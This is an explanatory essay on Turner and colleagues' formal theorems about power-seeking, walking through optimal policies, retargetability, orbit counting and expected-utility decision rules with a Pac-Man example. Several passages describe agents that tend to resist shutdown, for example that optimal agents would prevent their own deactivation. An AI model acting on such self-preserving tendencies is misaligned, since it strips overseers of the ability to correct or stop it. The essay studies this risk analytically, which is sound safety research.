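# Retargetable decision-makers and power-seeking beyond optimal policies

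## Background: from optimal policies to redirectable ones

A decision-maker is retargetable when changing one of its inputs, usually the one that encodes its goal, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The term belongs to a small mathematical literature on AI risk, most of it by Alexander Matt Turner, who began it as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. That literature is about whether capable AI systems would tend to seek power regardless of their goals.

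Informal arguments that AI systems would seek power go back at least to 2008. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell each argued that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to stay in operation and gather resources, since it can achieve very little without either. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky's illustration was a machine that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole planet into computers to do it. Critics, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, replied that such stories attribute human drives to machines that need not have them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addressed the part of this dispute that can be settled by proof. Its theorems, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, concern agents that choose perfectly. The work on retargetability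 examines how much remains true of agents that do not.

### The vocabulary, at one junction in Pac-Man

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A simplified example from the arcade game Pac-Man, used in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), is enough to introduce them. Pac-Man stands at a junction. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. The example assumes that the game can end in only these three ways.

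The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here the program that moves Pac-Man. Its *environment* is everything the choices act on (the maze, the ghost, the fruit), and a *state* is one complete configuration of that environment. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, for example "go right at the junction, then take the cherry". A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives the number for each state it visits. A *discount rate*, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, with a reward t steps from now multiplied by γ^t. A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

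An *outcome* is a result that the agent can bring about. At the junction, the outcomes are the three final states, but in other settings they can be final screens or whole histories of play. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. An agent with these utilities most prefers to die immediately, which is odd but coherent. If an agent stays in its final state forever and cares only about its average reward per step, only the reward of that final state matters to it, so the reward function and the utility function are equivalent in this example.

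A plan can have an uncertain outcome. For example, Pac-Man might go right and then toss a coin to choose between the two fruits. That plan gives the cherry and the apple a probability of one half each and the ghost zero. Such a list of probabilities is called an *outcome lottery*. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities, which is 2.5 with the numbers above. Walking straight into the ghost is a degenerate lottery, with all its probability on one outcome and an expected utility of 10. In the literature, C denotes the set of all options, A a smaller subset (here the ghost alone) and B a larger one (the cherry and the apple).

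### The optimal-policy theorem

An optimal agent turns left at the junction if the ghost has utility 10 and right if either fruit does, so we can't say which way it will turn without specifying the utilities. Turner and colleagues got around this by considering many reward functions together and comparing each one with its own rearrangements.

There are six ways to assign the numbers 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The ghost receives the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the best outcome lies to the right. The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a utility function ranks the ghost strictly first, swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's gives a utility function for which going right is optimal, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. Survival is optimal in more of the rearrangements because more of the outcomes require it. Turner and colleagues describe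 this as a vote among the rearrangements. They proved in general that the larger set of options never loses the vote, and that under a mild further condition it sometimes wins outright. The two-to-one margin in the example is a stronger result, and only the later paper proved such margins in general.

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many states and actions in which the next state depends, possibly with some randomness, only on the current state and action. The agent sees the state in full. The argument relies on symmetry. If an agent must choose between two branches, and the possibilities down one include a relabelled copy of those down the other, the branch with the extra possibilities tends to be optimal, in the sense of the vote.

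How strict this requirement is depends on how the agent discounts future reward. To cover every discount rate, the theorem needs the two branches to match step by step. In a September 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who wants groceries and can call a friend either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you, get out of my life". Every option that remains after the insult also remains after the polite call, which keeps the lift available too. Turner called the step-by-step match a delicate requirement, and few large environments will meet it exactly.

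The requirement is much looser for agents that care only about average reward over an unlimited future. Only the places where such an agent could end up need to match, whether those are final states or cycles it repeats forever, because what it does on the way doesn't affect its average. This version covers the full game of Pac-Man, provided that the game-over screen shows the final layout of the board. Dying at the junction leads to one such screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings within reach, many of them on later levels. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though the great majority of reward functions have nothing to do with the game's own score. Designers often represent the shutdown of a real machine in the same way, as a state that the agent can enter and never leave. Turner and colleagues therefore concluded that agents that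 are optimal in this sense would generally prevent their own deactivation if they physically could.

### Power as average attainable value

To call this behaviour power-seeking one needs a definition of power. Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals; money is power because it helps with most of them. For a single reward function R, the ability to achieve the goal from a state s is the *optimal value* V\*(s, γ), the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect from s onwards. Averaging this over many reward functions gives a measure of how well placed the agent is for goals in general. Two repairs are necessary. The agent earns the reward for s itself merely by standing there, so the formula subtracts it, and a scaling factor stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1:

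Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. A dead Pac-Man stays dead, so his power is the average of one draw, 1/2. If Pac-Man can move next to either the cherry or the apple and then stays there, he can pick the better of two draws, so his power is their expected maximum, 2/3. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

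The figure depends heavily on which reward functions go into the average. If all the weight goes to one that rewards only being dead, death becomes the most powerful state in the game. Turner and colleagues therefore use the vote here too, comparing a distribution over reward functions with its rearrangements. Optimal agents also don't always take the most powerful option. On AXRP, Turner imagined someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one, and who could spend an extra step upgrading the device to reach that place too. The upgrade adds a little power, but it wastes a step for nearly every destination.

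### Why optimality is the weak point

Optimal policies are rare outside toy problems. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman learned policies are seldom optimal in high-dimensional environments, and that most real tasks are only partially observable. Their theory gives the agent the complete state of the world, but a real agent might get only a camera image. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that cannot see around a corner may not know there is an apple there. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to such cases but had not proved it.

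Real agents are rarely optimal, and assuming that they are can also distort the study of power-seeking. Filan raised with Turner the classic example of a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. According to the informal argument, the machine will want a great many computers. But an *optimal* policy doesn't need them, because one available policy is simply to write down the correct digits, and the definition of optimality ignores the work of finding that policy. Turner replied that assuming optimality can also exaggerate what an agent is able to do. Under the definition of power above, anybody has the power to win the lottery, because there exists a policy of buying the ticket with the right number. He and his co-authors had added a variant of the definition that relaxes the optimality assumption, but the theorems about what agents tend to do still relied on it.

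Turner said in that interview that the paper by itself should not significantly change our views about real-world AI risk. That seems right. The theorem shows what the structure of a finite environment rewards when agents are optimal and can observe everything. It doesn't model training, so it can't establish whether a trained program with limited resources and limited observations will respond to that structure.

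### From a rolling ball to a theorem

The idea that replaced optimality came from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which was written for a different purpose, to define optimization as a physical process. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess is an optimizing system, because it still arrives at 1.414 if the guess is overwritten halfway through. A ball rolling into a valley is another, because it still reaches the bottom if it is nudged along the way.

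Flint then lists ways in which optimizing systems differ, including *retargetability*, which is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target without stopping it from optimizing. His example is a robot that moves a vase to a certain spot. Changing a few of its memory registers would make it move the vase to another spot just as competently. No change that small would make the ball roll somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. The ball reaches its target about as dependably as any system could, yet no microscopic change can redirect it, so retargetability is not the same as optimizing well.

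Turner borrowed the notion but dropped the requirement that the change be microscopic. He required only that the change be to a single parameter of the procedure that selects the agent's policy, such as the utility function. At the time of the AXRP interview, he had results that went beyond optimality but had not yet published them. He did so later in 2021, in a blog post that used satisficers as its running example. A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility clears some threshold. Turner argued that satisficers have the same kind of tendency to seek power as maximisers, even though one might hope that an agent content with "good enough" would have no particular use for it.

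Two more versions of the argument followed, both formal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (May 2022), gives the optimal-policy theorems in one chapter and the generalization in the next. The conference paper, by Turner and his supervisor, Tadepalli, appeared at NeurIPS 2022. It drops the assumption of optimality and shows that, under somewhat complicated conditions, a branch with many times more options produces a correspondingly stronger tendency, a question the earlier paper had left open. A footnote gives Turner's more recent view that a reward function need not describe what a trained network ends up pursuing.

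The argument at the junction starts with a utility function that sends Pac-Man to the ghost and swaps two of its entries to get one that sends him to a fruit. The central idea is that this argument only requires the agent's choice to change when the utilities are swapped. An optimal agent meets that condition. So does an agent that always heads for the outcome with the lowest utility, and so does one that often errs but errs less often when more is at stake. The argument does not apply to an agent that goes left whatever its utility function. On this account, if most goals lead a decision-maker to stay alive and keep its options open, that is because changing its goal can redirect its choice from the few outcomes available without power to the many that require it. This explanation applies whether or not the decision-maker chooses well.

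## The retargetability condition and the counting theorem

Giving the ghost's utility to a fruit was enough to make Pac-Man turn right instead of left at the junction. Turner and Tadepalli generalize this to any procedure with an input that can be rearranged, whether or not the procedure is an agent. Their definitions require only a function f that takes a parameter θ and returns a number for each of two option sets, A and B, with no mention of power or utilities. These numbers, written f(A | θ) and f(B | θ), are usually the probabilities that the procedure picks something from each set, but any real numbers will do. A parameter *favours* B if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ), favours A if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), and is tied if the two are equal.

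### Orbits

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed number of items. Three outcomes have six permutations. One leaves everything in place, three swap a pair, and two rotate all three. In general, d items have d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 permutations. Applying a permutation φ to a parameter θ gives a new parameter, φ·θ. If we list utilities in the order ghost, cherry, apple, then swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0).

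The *orbit* of a parameter is the set of all the parameters that permutations can turn it into, including itself. The orbit of (10, 5, 0) has six members:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice of a utility maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left, to the ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left, to the ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right, to the cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right, to the cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right, to the apple |
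| 0 | 5 | 10 | right, to the apple |

Some orbits are smaller. The orbit of (10, 0, 0) has three members, because exchanging the two zeros changes nothing, and (5, 5, 5) is alone in its orbit. No orbit has more than d! members, and different orbits never overlap. Infinitely many utility functions favour the ghost and infinitely many favour the fruit, so comparing the totals would be pointless, but within a single orbit both numbers are finite and can be compared.

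The parameter space Θ, the set of parameters that we regard as possible inputs, may contain only part of an orbit. The *orbit inside Θ* is the part it contains. Turner and Tadepalli can then define what it means for most parameters to favour B. Their relation holds with ratio n if, for every parameter in Θ, the orbit inside Θ satisfies

(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A).

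In their notation this is f(B | θ) ≥ⁿ f(A | θ), with "most: Θ" as a subscript to the inequality sign. For the maximiser in the table, four members of the orbit favour B and two favour A, so that orbit allows n = 2 but not n = 3. The relation holds only if the inequality holds in every orbit. Ties count for neither side. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so a parameter that gives B a 51% chance counts as much as one that makes B certain.

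Ignoring the size of the lead has the awkward consequence that the relation can be cyclic, as a reader pointed out in reply to the online announcement of Turner and Tadepalli's paper. Suppose the parameter can be 1, 2 or 3, and that under these values in turn, option X scores 1, 2, 3, option Y scores 3, 1, 2, and option Z scores 2, 3, 1. Then X beats Y under two of the three parameters, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle when there are three candidates.

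The reader suggested comparing the options' total scores over the orbit instead, leaving out ties. This makes such circles impossible but requires a stricter condition on the procedure, because the permutation would have to give B a lead at least as large as the one A had. The reader later commented that circles cannot arise if f takes only the values 0 and 1, which covers the original question of whether a set contains an optimal option. The defect seems harmless for comparisons between two fixed sets, such as dying and surviving, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to rank many kinds of outcome by how strongly parameters in general favour them.

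### What the condition requires

In the basic version of the condition, a procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. For a maximiser that breaks ties at random, swapping the ghost's and cherry's utilities is such a permutation. If Θ is *closed under permutation*, meaning that it contains every rearrangement of each of its members, simple retargetability guarantees that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

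Getting a ratio above one requires several permutations and more care. A procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for each orbit, one can choose n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that satisfy three clauses for every member θ of the orbit inside Θ that favours A:

1. **Flipping.** Each φᵢ·θ favours B.
2. **Admissibility.** Each φᵢ·θ belongs to Θ.
3. **No collisions.** If i and j are different, φᵢ·θ is never the same parameter as φⱼ·θ′, where θ′ is any member of the orbit inside Θ that favours A (possibly θ itself).

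The choice of permutations may vary from one orbit to another, but not within an orbit.

The no-collisions clause requires that no two of the n permutations produce the same parameter, even when they start from different parameters that favour A. Requiring only that they turn any given parameter into n different ones would be too weak, as the maximiser shows. Four of the six permutations (two of the swaps and both rotations) give the ghost's number to a fruit and so flip the choice. Applied to (10, 5, 0), they produce four different utility functions, so the weaker requirement would imply that four times as many members favour the fruit. The table shows only twice as many, because applying the same four permutations to (10, 0, 5) produces the same four utility functions in a different order, so counting four for each starting point counts every one twice. *Power-seeking can be probable and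 predictive for trained agents* (2023), which restates the definition for an agent choosing between two sets of actions, labels this clause "Permutations have disjoint images". The *image* of a permutation here is the set of parameters it produces from all the ones that favour A, and disjoint images have no parameters in common.

### The count

The theorem, which has a short proof, is that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit inside Θ at least n times as many members favour B as favour A.

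Let k be the number of members that favour A in any given orbit inside Θ. If k is zero, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, applying φ₁ to each of the k members gives parameters in the same orbit, because rearranging a rearrangement gives another rearrangement. These parameters belong to Θ by the admissibility clause and favour B by the flipping clause. They are all different because φ₁ is reversible. So φ₁ alone produces k members that favour B.

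The same reasoning gives k members for φ₂, another k for φ₃ and so on. By the no-collisions clause, none of them appears in two of these groups. Therefore

(number that favour B) ≥ (size of image 1) + … + (size of image n) = n × k,

which is the claim. The inequality allows for further members that favour B and that none of the chosen permutations produces.

In the running example, k is 2. Swapping the ghost's and cherry's numbers turns (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), where the cherry has the 10. Swapping the ghost's and apple's numbers turns them into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10), where the apple has the 10. The two swaps never produce the same member, because the cherry and the apple can't both have the 10. These four members favour the fruit and no others do, so the bound is exact here.

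The theorem also limits how much of an orbit can favour A. Suppose a members favour A, b favour B and t are tied. The share favouring A is a / (a + b + t). Since b is at least n × a, this share is at most a / (a + na), or 1 / (n + 1). So at least n / (n + 1) of every orbit inside Θ either favours B or is tied. With n = 2 that is two thirds, and with n = 500 it is about 99.8%.

Because of the words "or is tied", the relation can hold even when the agent favors neither option. For example, an agent at the junction might ignore its utilities and toss a fair coin to choose between left and right. Every parameter is then tied, so the relation holds for every n and 100% of each orbit counts towards the bound, even though the agent dies half the time.

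### Small cases that test the clauses

Turner and Tadepalli include a chooser that has no utility function. Its parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and it goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the right otherwise. Permutations act on the number, so swapping 1 with 4 turns the parameter 1 into 4, and all six numbers form one orbit. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers turns the parameter 1 into five different parameters, all of which make the chooser go right. The chooser is therefore 5-retargetable, and five of its six parameter values make it go right.

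This ratio does not depend on there being two fruits and one ghost. If we reverse the rule, so that the chooser goes right only when the number is 1, the theorem gives five to one in favour of the ghost. Turner's thesis states the definitions for a choice between box A and box B, and they do not depend on how much either box contains. To conclude that larger sets of outcomes are favoured, one must separately show that rearranging the parameter rearranges the outcomes in a matching way. Turner and Tadepalli do this by looking for copies of A inside B.

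The paper's example of a procedure that isn't retargetable is a "stubborn" agent, which goes left whatever its utilities. For this agent, all six members of our orbit favour A.

A chooser that always goes right, whatever its parameter, *does* satisfy the definition. It has no parameters that favour A, so the clauses hold automatically for every n. A chooser that picks one of the three outcomes uniformly at random also satisfies it, since the fruits have a combined probability of two thirds under every parameter. Turner and Tadepalli accept that such a chooser is only trivially retargetable, but the formal term still covers some procedures that nobody can redirect. If an agent stays alive out of a fixed habit, the theorem correctly counts its parameters as favouring survival, but the possibility of retargeting it doesn't explain why it survives.

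Parameters with repeated entries can also break the retargetability condition. No permutation changes the constant utility function (5, 5, 5), so a procedure that favours the ghost there can't satisfy the flipping clause. A maximiser that breaks ties at random avoids this problem, because with equal utilities it picks a fruit two thirds of the time. A maximiser that breaks ties by going left favours the ghost at (5, 5, 5) and at two of the three members of the orbit of (10, 10, 0). The relation then fails for the full space of utility functions, even though this agent behaves exactly like the other maximiser whenever the three utilities differ. Restricting Θ to utility functions with three different numbers restores the ratio of two to one. Turner and Tadepalli similarly require each item to carry a different positive reward in one of their video-game examples.

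Restricting Θ can also break retargetability. Suppose the only possible inputs are (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5) and (5, 10, 0). Swapping the ghost's and cherry's numbers in (10, 0, 5) gives (0, 10, 5), which isn't in Θ, so this swap violates the admissibility clause. No other choice of permutation helps, because a maximiser chooses the ghost on two of the three inputs. If Θ instead contains the whole orbit except (10, 0, 5), the maximiser chooses the ghost on one input and a fruit on four. With only one starting point, the four permutations that give the ghost's number to a fruit no longer collide, so the maximiser is 4-retargetable. The decision rule is the same in both cases, so the difference in ratio comes entirely from which inputs we regard as possible. The theorem doesn't determine which inputs those should be, and it doesn't turn a count of inputs into a probability that someone will choose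 one of them.

The last case satisfies the flipping and admissibility clauses for two permutations but still yields only a ratio of one to one. Turner and Tadepalli's version uses the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the version here uses 0, 5 and 10 instead. The procedure favours the ghost for the three utility functions in the left-hand column below and the fruits for the other three in the orbit.

| Favours the ghost | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
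|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 5) | (10, 0, 5) | (5, 10, 0) |
| (5, 0, 10) | (0, 5, 10) | (10, 0, 5) |
| (10, 5, 0) | (5, 10, 0) | (0, 5, 10) |

Each swap turns every parameter that favours the ghost into one that favours the fruits. The second and third columns contain the same three utility functions, so the count is three against three, not two to one.

In this procedure, a single swap always takes a member of one group of three to a member of the other. Swapping the cherry's and apple's numbers therefore flips the choice as well, so each of the three swaps works individually, but the ratio is still one to one. So we can't infer a ratio higher than one to one just from the number of ways to redirect a procedure.

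### Is the theorem nearly trivial?

One could object that the theorem barely goes beyond its premise. The definition of n-retargetability already provides n reversible maps from the parameters that favour A to parameters that favour B, with no overlap between their images, which is nearly the same as saying that n times as many parameters favour B. One might suspect that the real question, whether most parameters lead to power-seeking, has only been replaced by the question of whether the definition is satisfied.

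This is a fair description of the proof. The premise is in fact stronger than the conclusion. Suppose a procedure favours the ghost for (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5) and the fruits for the other four members of the orbit. The two-to-one ratio holds within this orbit, but the procedure isn't 2-retargetable. Each rotation takes one of the two parameters that favour the ghost to the other, so neither rotation switches both to the fruits. Each of the three swaps switches both, but the images under any two swaps overlap. So if we could list a procedure's choices and only wanted to establish the ratio, it would be simpler to count them.

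The theorem is useful when we can't list the decisions for every rearrangement of the parameter. For example, a learning algorithm may take a reward function as its parameter and run for days before it produces a policy, so running it on every rearrangement of the reward is impractical. We can sometimes use symmetry to establish the three clauses without working out any decisions.

At the junction, suppose we know only that an agent always ends up at one of the three outcomes and ignores their labels, so if two outcomes exchange utilities, they also exchange probabilities, and the third outcome's probability stays the same. Suppose also that every rearrangement of a possible utility function is itself possible, which settles admissibility. If the agent favours the ghost under some utility function, the ghost's probability must be above one half. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's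 then gives the cherry a probability above one half, so the agent favours the fruits. Swapping it with the apple's works in the same way. The two swaps can't produce the same utility function, even when they start from different ones, because the cherry and the apple would then both have a probability above one half.

The agent is therefore 2-retargetable, and its utility functions favour survival by at least two to one in every orbit. We did not need to know how it makes decisions. Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to larger sets of outcomes and to all decision rules that depend only on expected utility. They say the main advantage of their approach is that it supports conclusions about most parameters even when computing the decision for any particular one is impractical.

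The argument does not need exact symmetry. In the appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general lemma that uses inequalities instead. The main inequality at the junction requires a fruit that has received the ghost's utility to be at least as likely as the ghost was before. An agent that is partial to fruit can satisfy this. Another inequality rules out collisions like the one in the last table. If a utility function favours the fruits, swapping the ghost's number with one fruit's must not lower the other fruit's score. The odd procedure violates this. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, swapping the ghost's and cherry's numbers in (10, 0, 5) lowers the apple's score from 2 to 0, although the apple's own utility stays at 5.

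The counting step is elementary, as the objection says, but the result isn't empty, because some procedures don't treat outcomes evenly enough to satisfy the condition. The stubborn chooser fails the main inequality because a fruit that receives the ghost's utility still has no chance of being selected. Whether a milder preference for the ghost also breaks the condition depends on how large it is compared with the effect of the utilities.

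## Decision rules that depend only on expected utility

Many standard decision rules have no built-in bias towards particular options. A maximiser that goes to the ghost does so because the ghost has the highest utility, and it would go to the cherry for the same reason. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule *EU-determined* if its choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options, not on which options they are. They prove that every such rule tends to choose from a larger set of options rather than a smaller one, whether it maximises expected utility, minimises it or uses it in some other way. The theorem depends on a technical definition of "larger".

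### Copies of a set

If we list probabilities in the order ghost, cherry, apple, the outcome lottery for walking into the ghost is (1, 0, 0) and the one for tossing a coin between the fruits is (0, ½, ½). A permutation rearranges these probabilities just as it rearranges utilities, so swapping the ghost and the cherry turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), a certain cherry. To apply a permutation to a set of options, we apply it to every lottery in the set. Turner and Tadepalli use only *involutions*, which are permutations that swap some pairs of outcomes and leave the rest alone, so applying one twice restores the original order.

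A set B *contains n copies* of a set A if there are n involutions φ₁, …, φₙ such that each φᵢ turns A into a subset Bᵢ of B and leaves the other copies unchanged. At the junction, swapping the ghost and the cherry turns {ghost} into {cherry} and leaves {apple} alone. Swapping the ghost and the apple turns {ghost} into {apple} and leaves {cherry} alone. The set {apple, cherry} therefore contains two copies of {ghost}.

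When every option guarantees a single outcome, the number of copies, n, is the size of B divided by the size of A, rounded down. For example, if three outcomes require dying (A) and ten require surviving (B), we can match the three death outcomes with three separate groups of three survival outcomes. That makes three copies, and the leftover survival outcome doesn't affect the count.

When options are gambles, having more of them on one side doesn't guarantee that most utility functions favour that side. Suppose Pac-Man can no longer choose a fruit directly. Going left still leads to the ghost for certain, but going right offers only two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, the other with these chances reversed. Relabelling outcomes never turns a certainty into a gamble, so the right-hand set contains no copy of the left-hand one. The utilities 10, 9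 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. An expected-utility maximiser goes left if the ghost is worth 10, because the better gamble is worth only 6.3, and also if the ghost is worth 9, because the better gamble is then worth 7. It therefore chooses the ghost under four of the six utility functions, although it has twice as many options on the right.

The definition does not require the larger set to be the one that involves power or survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this against the optimal-policy theorem. He takes one of Turner and colleagues' example environments and replaces its single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but can move freely between its states. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent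 could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

### The theorem and its proof

The expected utility of a lottery x under a utility function u is the sum x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d over the d outcomes. A rule is EU-determined if we can write the probability that it picks something from a set X, when the available options are C, as

p(X | C, u) = g(expected utilities of the options in X; expected utilities of the options in C).

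The function g takes two lists of unlabeled numbers. Repeated values count, but order does not matter. At the junction, the list for C is 10, 5, 0 under all six utility functions, so the rule must choose the ghost when the ghost is worth 10 with the same probability as it chooses the cherry when the cherry is worth 10.

This condition doesn't require the rule to be sensible. A rule that always picks the option whose expected utility is closest to 5 satisfies it. So does a rule that maximises expected utility if the highest number on the list is even and minimises it otherwise.

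Turner and Tadepalli prove that if B contains n copies of A, and each of the n involutions leaves the set of available options C unchanged, then any EU-determined rule for choosing from C favours B over A by at least n to one in every orbit of utility functions.

One is that relabelling the options and the utilities together changes nothing. Under (10, 5, 0), a coin toss between the cherry and the apple is worth 2.5. If we swap the ghost and the cherry in both the lottery and the utility function, we get a coin toss between the ghost and the apple under (5, 10, 0), which is also worth 2.5. The same products appear in the sum in a different order. An EU-determined rule therefore gives a relabelled set the same probability as the original, provided that we relabel the utilities and the available options too. If the relabelling leaves C as it was, we can drop C from the notation and write

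p(X | u) = p(φ·X | φ·u).

The rule is also at least as likely to pick from a set B as from any subset Bᵢ, because anything it picks from Bᵢ is also in B.

The last is that B contains the n copies. Suppose some utility function u favours A. Then for each involution φᵢ,

p(B | φᵢ·u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢ·u).

Both equalities come from relabelling, since φᵢ turns A into Bᵢ and Bᵢ back into A. Both weak inequalities hold because Bᵢ is part of B. The strict inequality is the assumption that u favours A. Comparing the ends of the chain shows that φᵢ·u favours B, so each of the n involutions flips the choice.

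We also need to show that two different involutions cannot turn utility functions that favour A into the same utility function, which is why each involution must leave the other copies alone. Suppose that u and u′ both favour A and that v = φᵢ·u = φⱼ·u′, with i ≠ j. The probability of Bᵢ under v equals the probability of A under u. Because φⱼ leaves Bᵢ unchanged, it also equals the probability of Bᵢ under u′. This is at most the probability of B under u′, which is less than the probability of A under u′. So A is less probable under u than under u′. Reversing the roles of u and u′ shows that A is also less probable under u′ than under u, which is impossible. The rule is therefore n-retargetable, and the counting theorem gives the ratio.

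### Why the available options must stay the same

The involutions must leave C unchanged. This holds automatically at the junction, because swapping two of the three certain outcomes gives the same three, but it can fail once gambles are available.

Suppose Pac-Man can choose the ghost, the cherry, the apple or a coin toss between the two fruits. Let B contain the last three options. It still contains two copies of the set that holds only the ghost. But swapping the ghost and the cherry turns the coin toss into one between the ghost and the apple, and Pac-Man has no such option. The list of expected utilities now differs from one utility function to another:

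| Ghost's utility | Expected utilities of the four options |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 5, 2.5, 0 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 5, 0 |
| 0 | 10, 7.5, 5, 0 |

One rule picks the option worth 10 if 2.5 is on the list, picks the option worth 0 if 7.5 is on the list, and otherwise picks at random between the two options worth 5. This rule uses only expected utilities, yet it always goes to the ghost under four of the six utility functions. Under the other two it goes there half the time, so it never favours B.

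The example shows that depending only on expected utility isn't enough, because the options can be identified from the list of their expected utilities. The symmetry requirement on C prevents this. Nobody would build the rule in the example by accident, and a maximiser or a minimiser with the same four options still favours B by four to two. Many real plans have uncertain results with irregular probabilities, so I expect the symmetry requirement to hold only approximately in most realistic settings.

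### Familiar rules on the same numbers

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to a list of standard rules, including maximising and minimising. The others need a short definition.

*Boltzmann choice* gives every option some chance but favours better ones exponentially. The probability of option x is

e^(EU(x)/T) / (sum of e^(EU(c)/T) over all options c in C),

where EU stands for expected utility and T is a positive number called the temperature. At a low temperature the rule almost maximises, and at a high one it is close to choosing at random. *Best-of-k sampling* draws k options at random, possibly with repeats, and takes the best of them. A satisficer, as before, picks at random among the options that reach its threshold, t. A *quantilizer* ranks the options, keeps the top fraction q of them as measured by a base distribution, and picks from that part in proportion to the base distribution.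 The theorem covers the case in which the base distribution is uniform.

The table gives the probability that each rule sends Pac-Man to the ghost. Each column of probabilities covers two of the six utility functions, because swapping the two fruits' utilities does not change this probability. The last column counts the utility functions that favour the fruits, favour the ghost, or do neither.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Fruits / ghost / tied |
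|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Minimise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 20 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| Best of two draws | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Satisfice, t = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| Satisfice, t = 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Satisfice, t = 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
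| Quantilize, q = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.9 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.259 | 6 / 0 / 0 |

An agent that minimises expected utility also tends to survive. Minimising u is the same as maximising −u, and the orbit of −u has the same structure as the orbit of u. The ghost is the worst outcome under two utility functions and a fruit is the worst under four, so the minimiser chooses a fruit, and survives, under most of them.

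The counts for the other rules depend on their settings. For Boltzmann choice, a utility function favours the ghost only if the ghost has utility 10 and e^(10/T) exceeds e^(5/T) + 1. If y = e^(5/T), the second condition is y² > y + 1, which holds when y is greater than the golden ratio, about 1.618. The critical temperature is therefore 5 / ln(1.618), or about 10.4. Below it, four utility functions favour the fruits and two favour the ghost. Above it, all six favour the fruits, including the two that assign the highest utility to dying.

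With more options on the right, the same thing happens at lower temperatures. Suppose the ghost is worth 10 and there are a thousand outcomes in which the agent survives, each worth 0. A maximiser always goes to the ghost and dies. A Boltzmann chooser does so about 96% of the time at T = 1, but only about 13% of the time at T = 2, because the thousand other outcomes are together more likely than the ghost, even though each is unlikely. At T = 2, then, the agent would usually not shut down even if its designer wanted it to and gave it a utility function that ranked shutdown highest.

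A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution has a similar turning point at q = 2/3. With q = 0.5, it keeps all of the best outcome's base probability (one third) and half of the second-best's (one sixth), so it picks the best outcome two thirds of the time and the count is four to two. For q above 2/3, no single outcome reaches a probability of one half, so all six utility functions favour the fruits. Best-of-k sampling gives a count of six to nil at k = 1, where it is a random choice, and four to two from k = 2 onwards.

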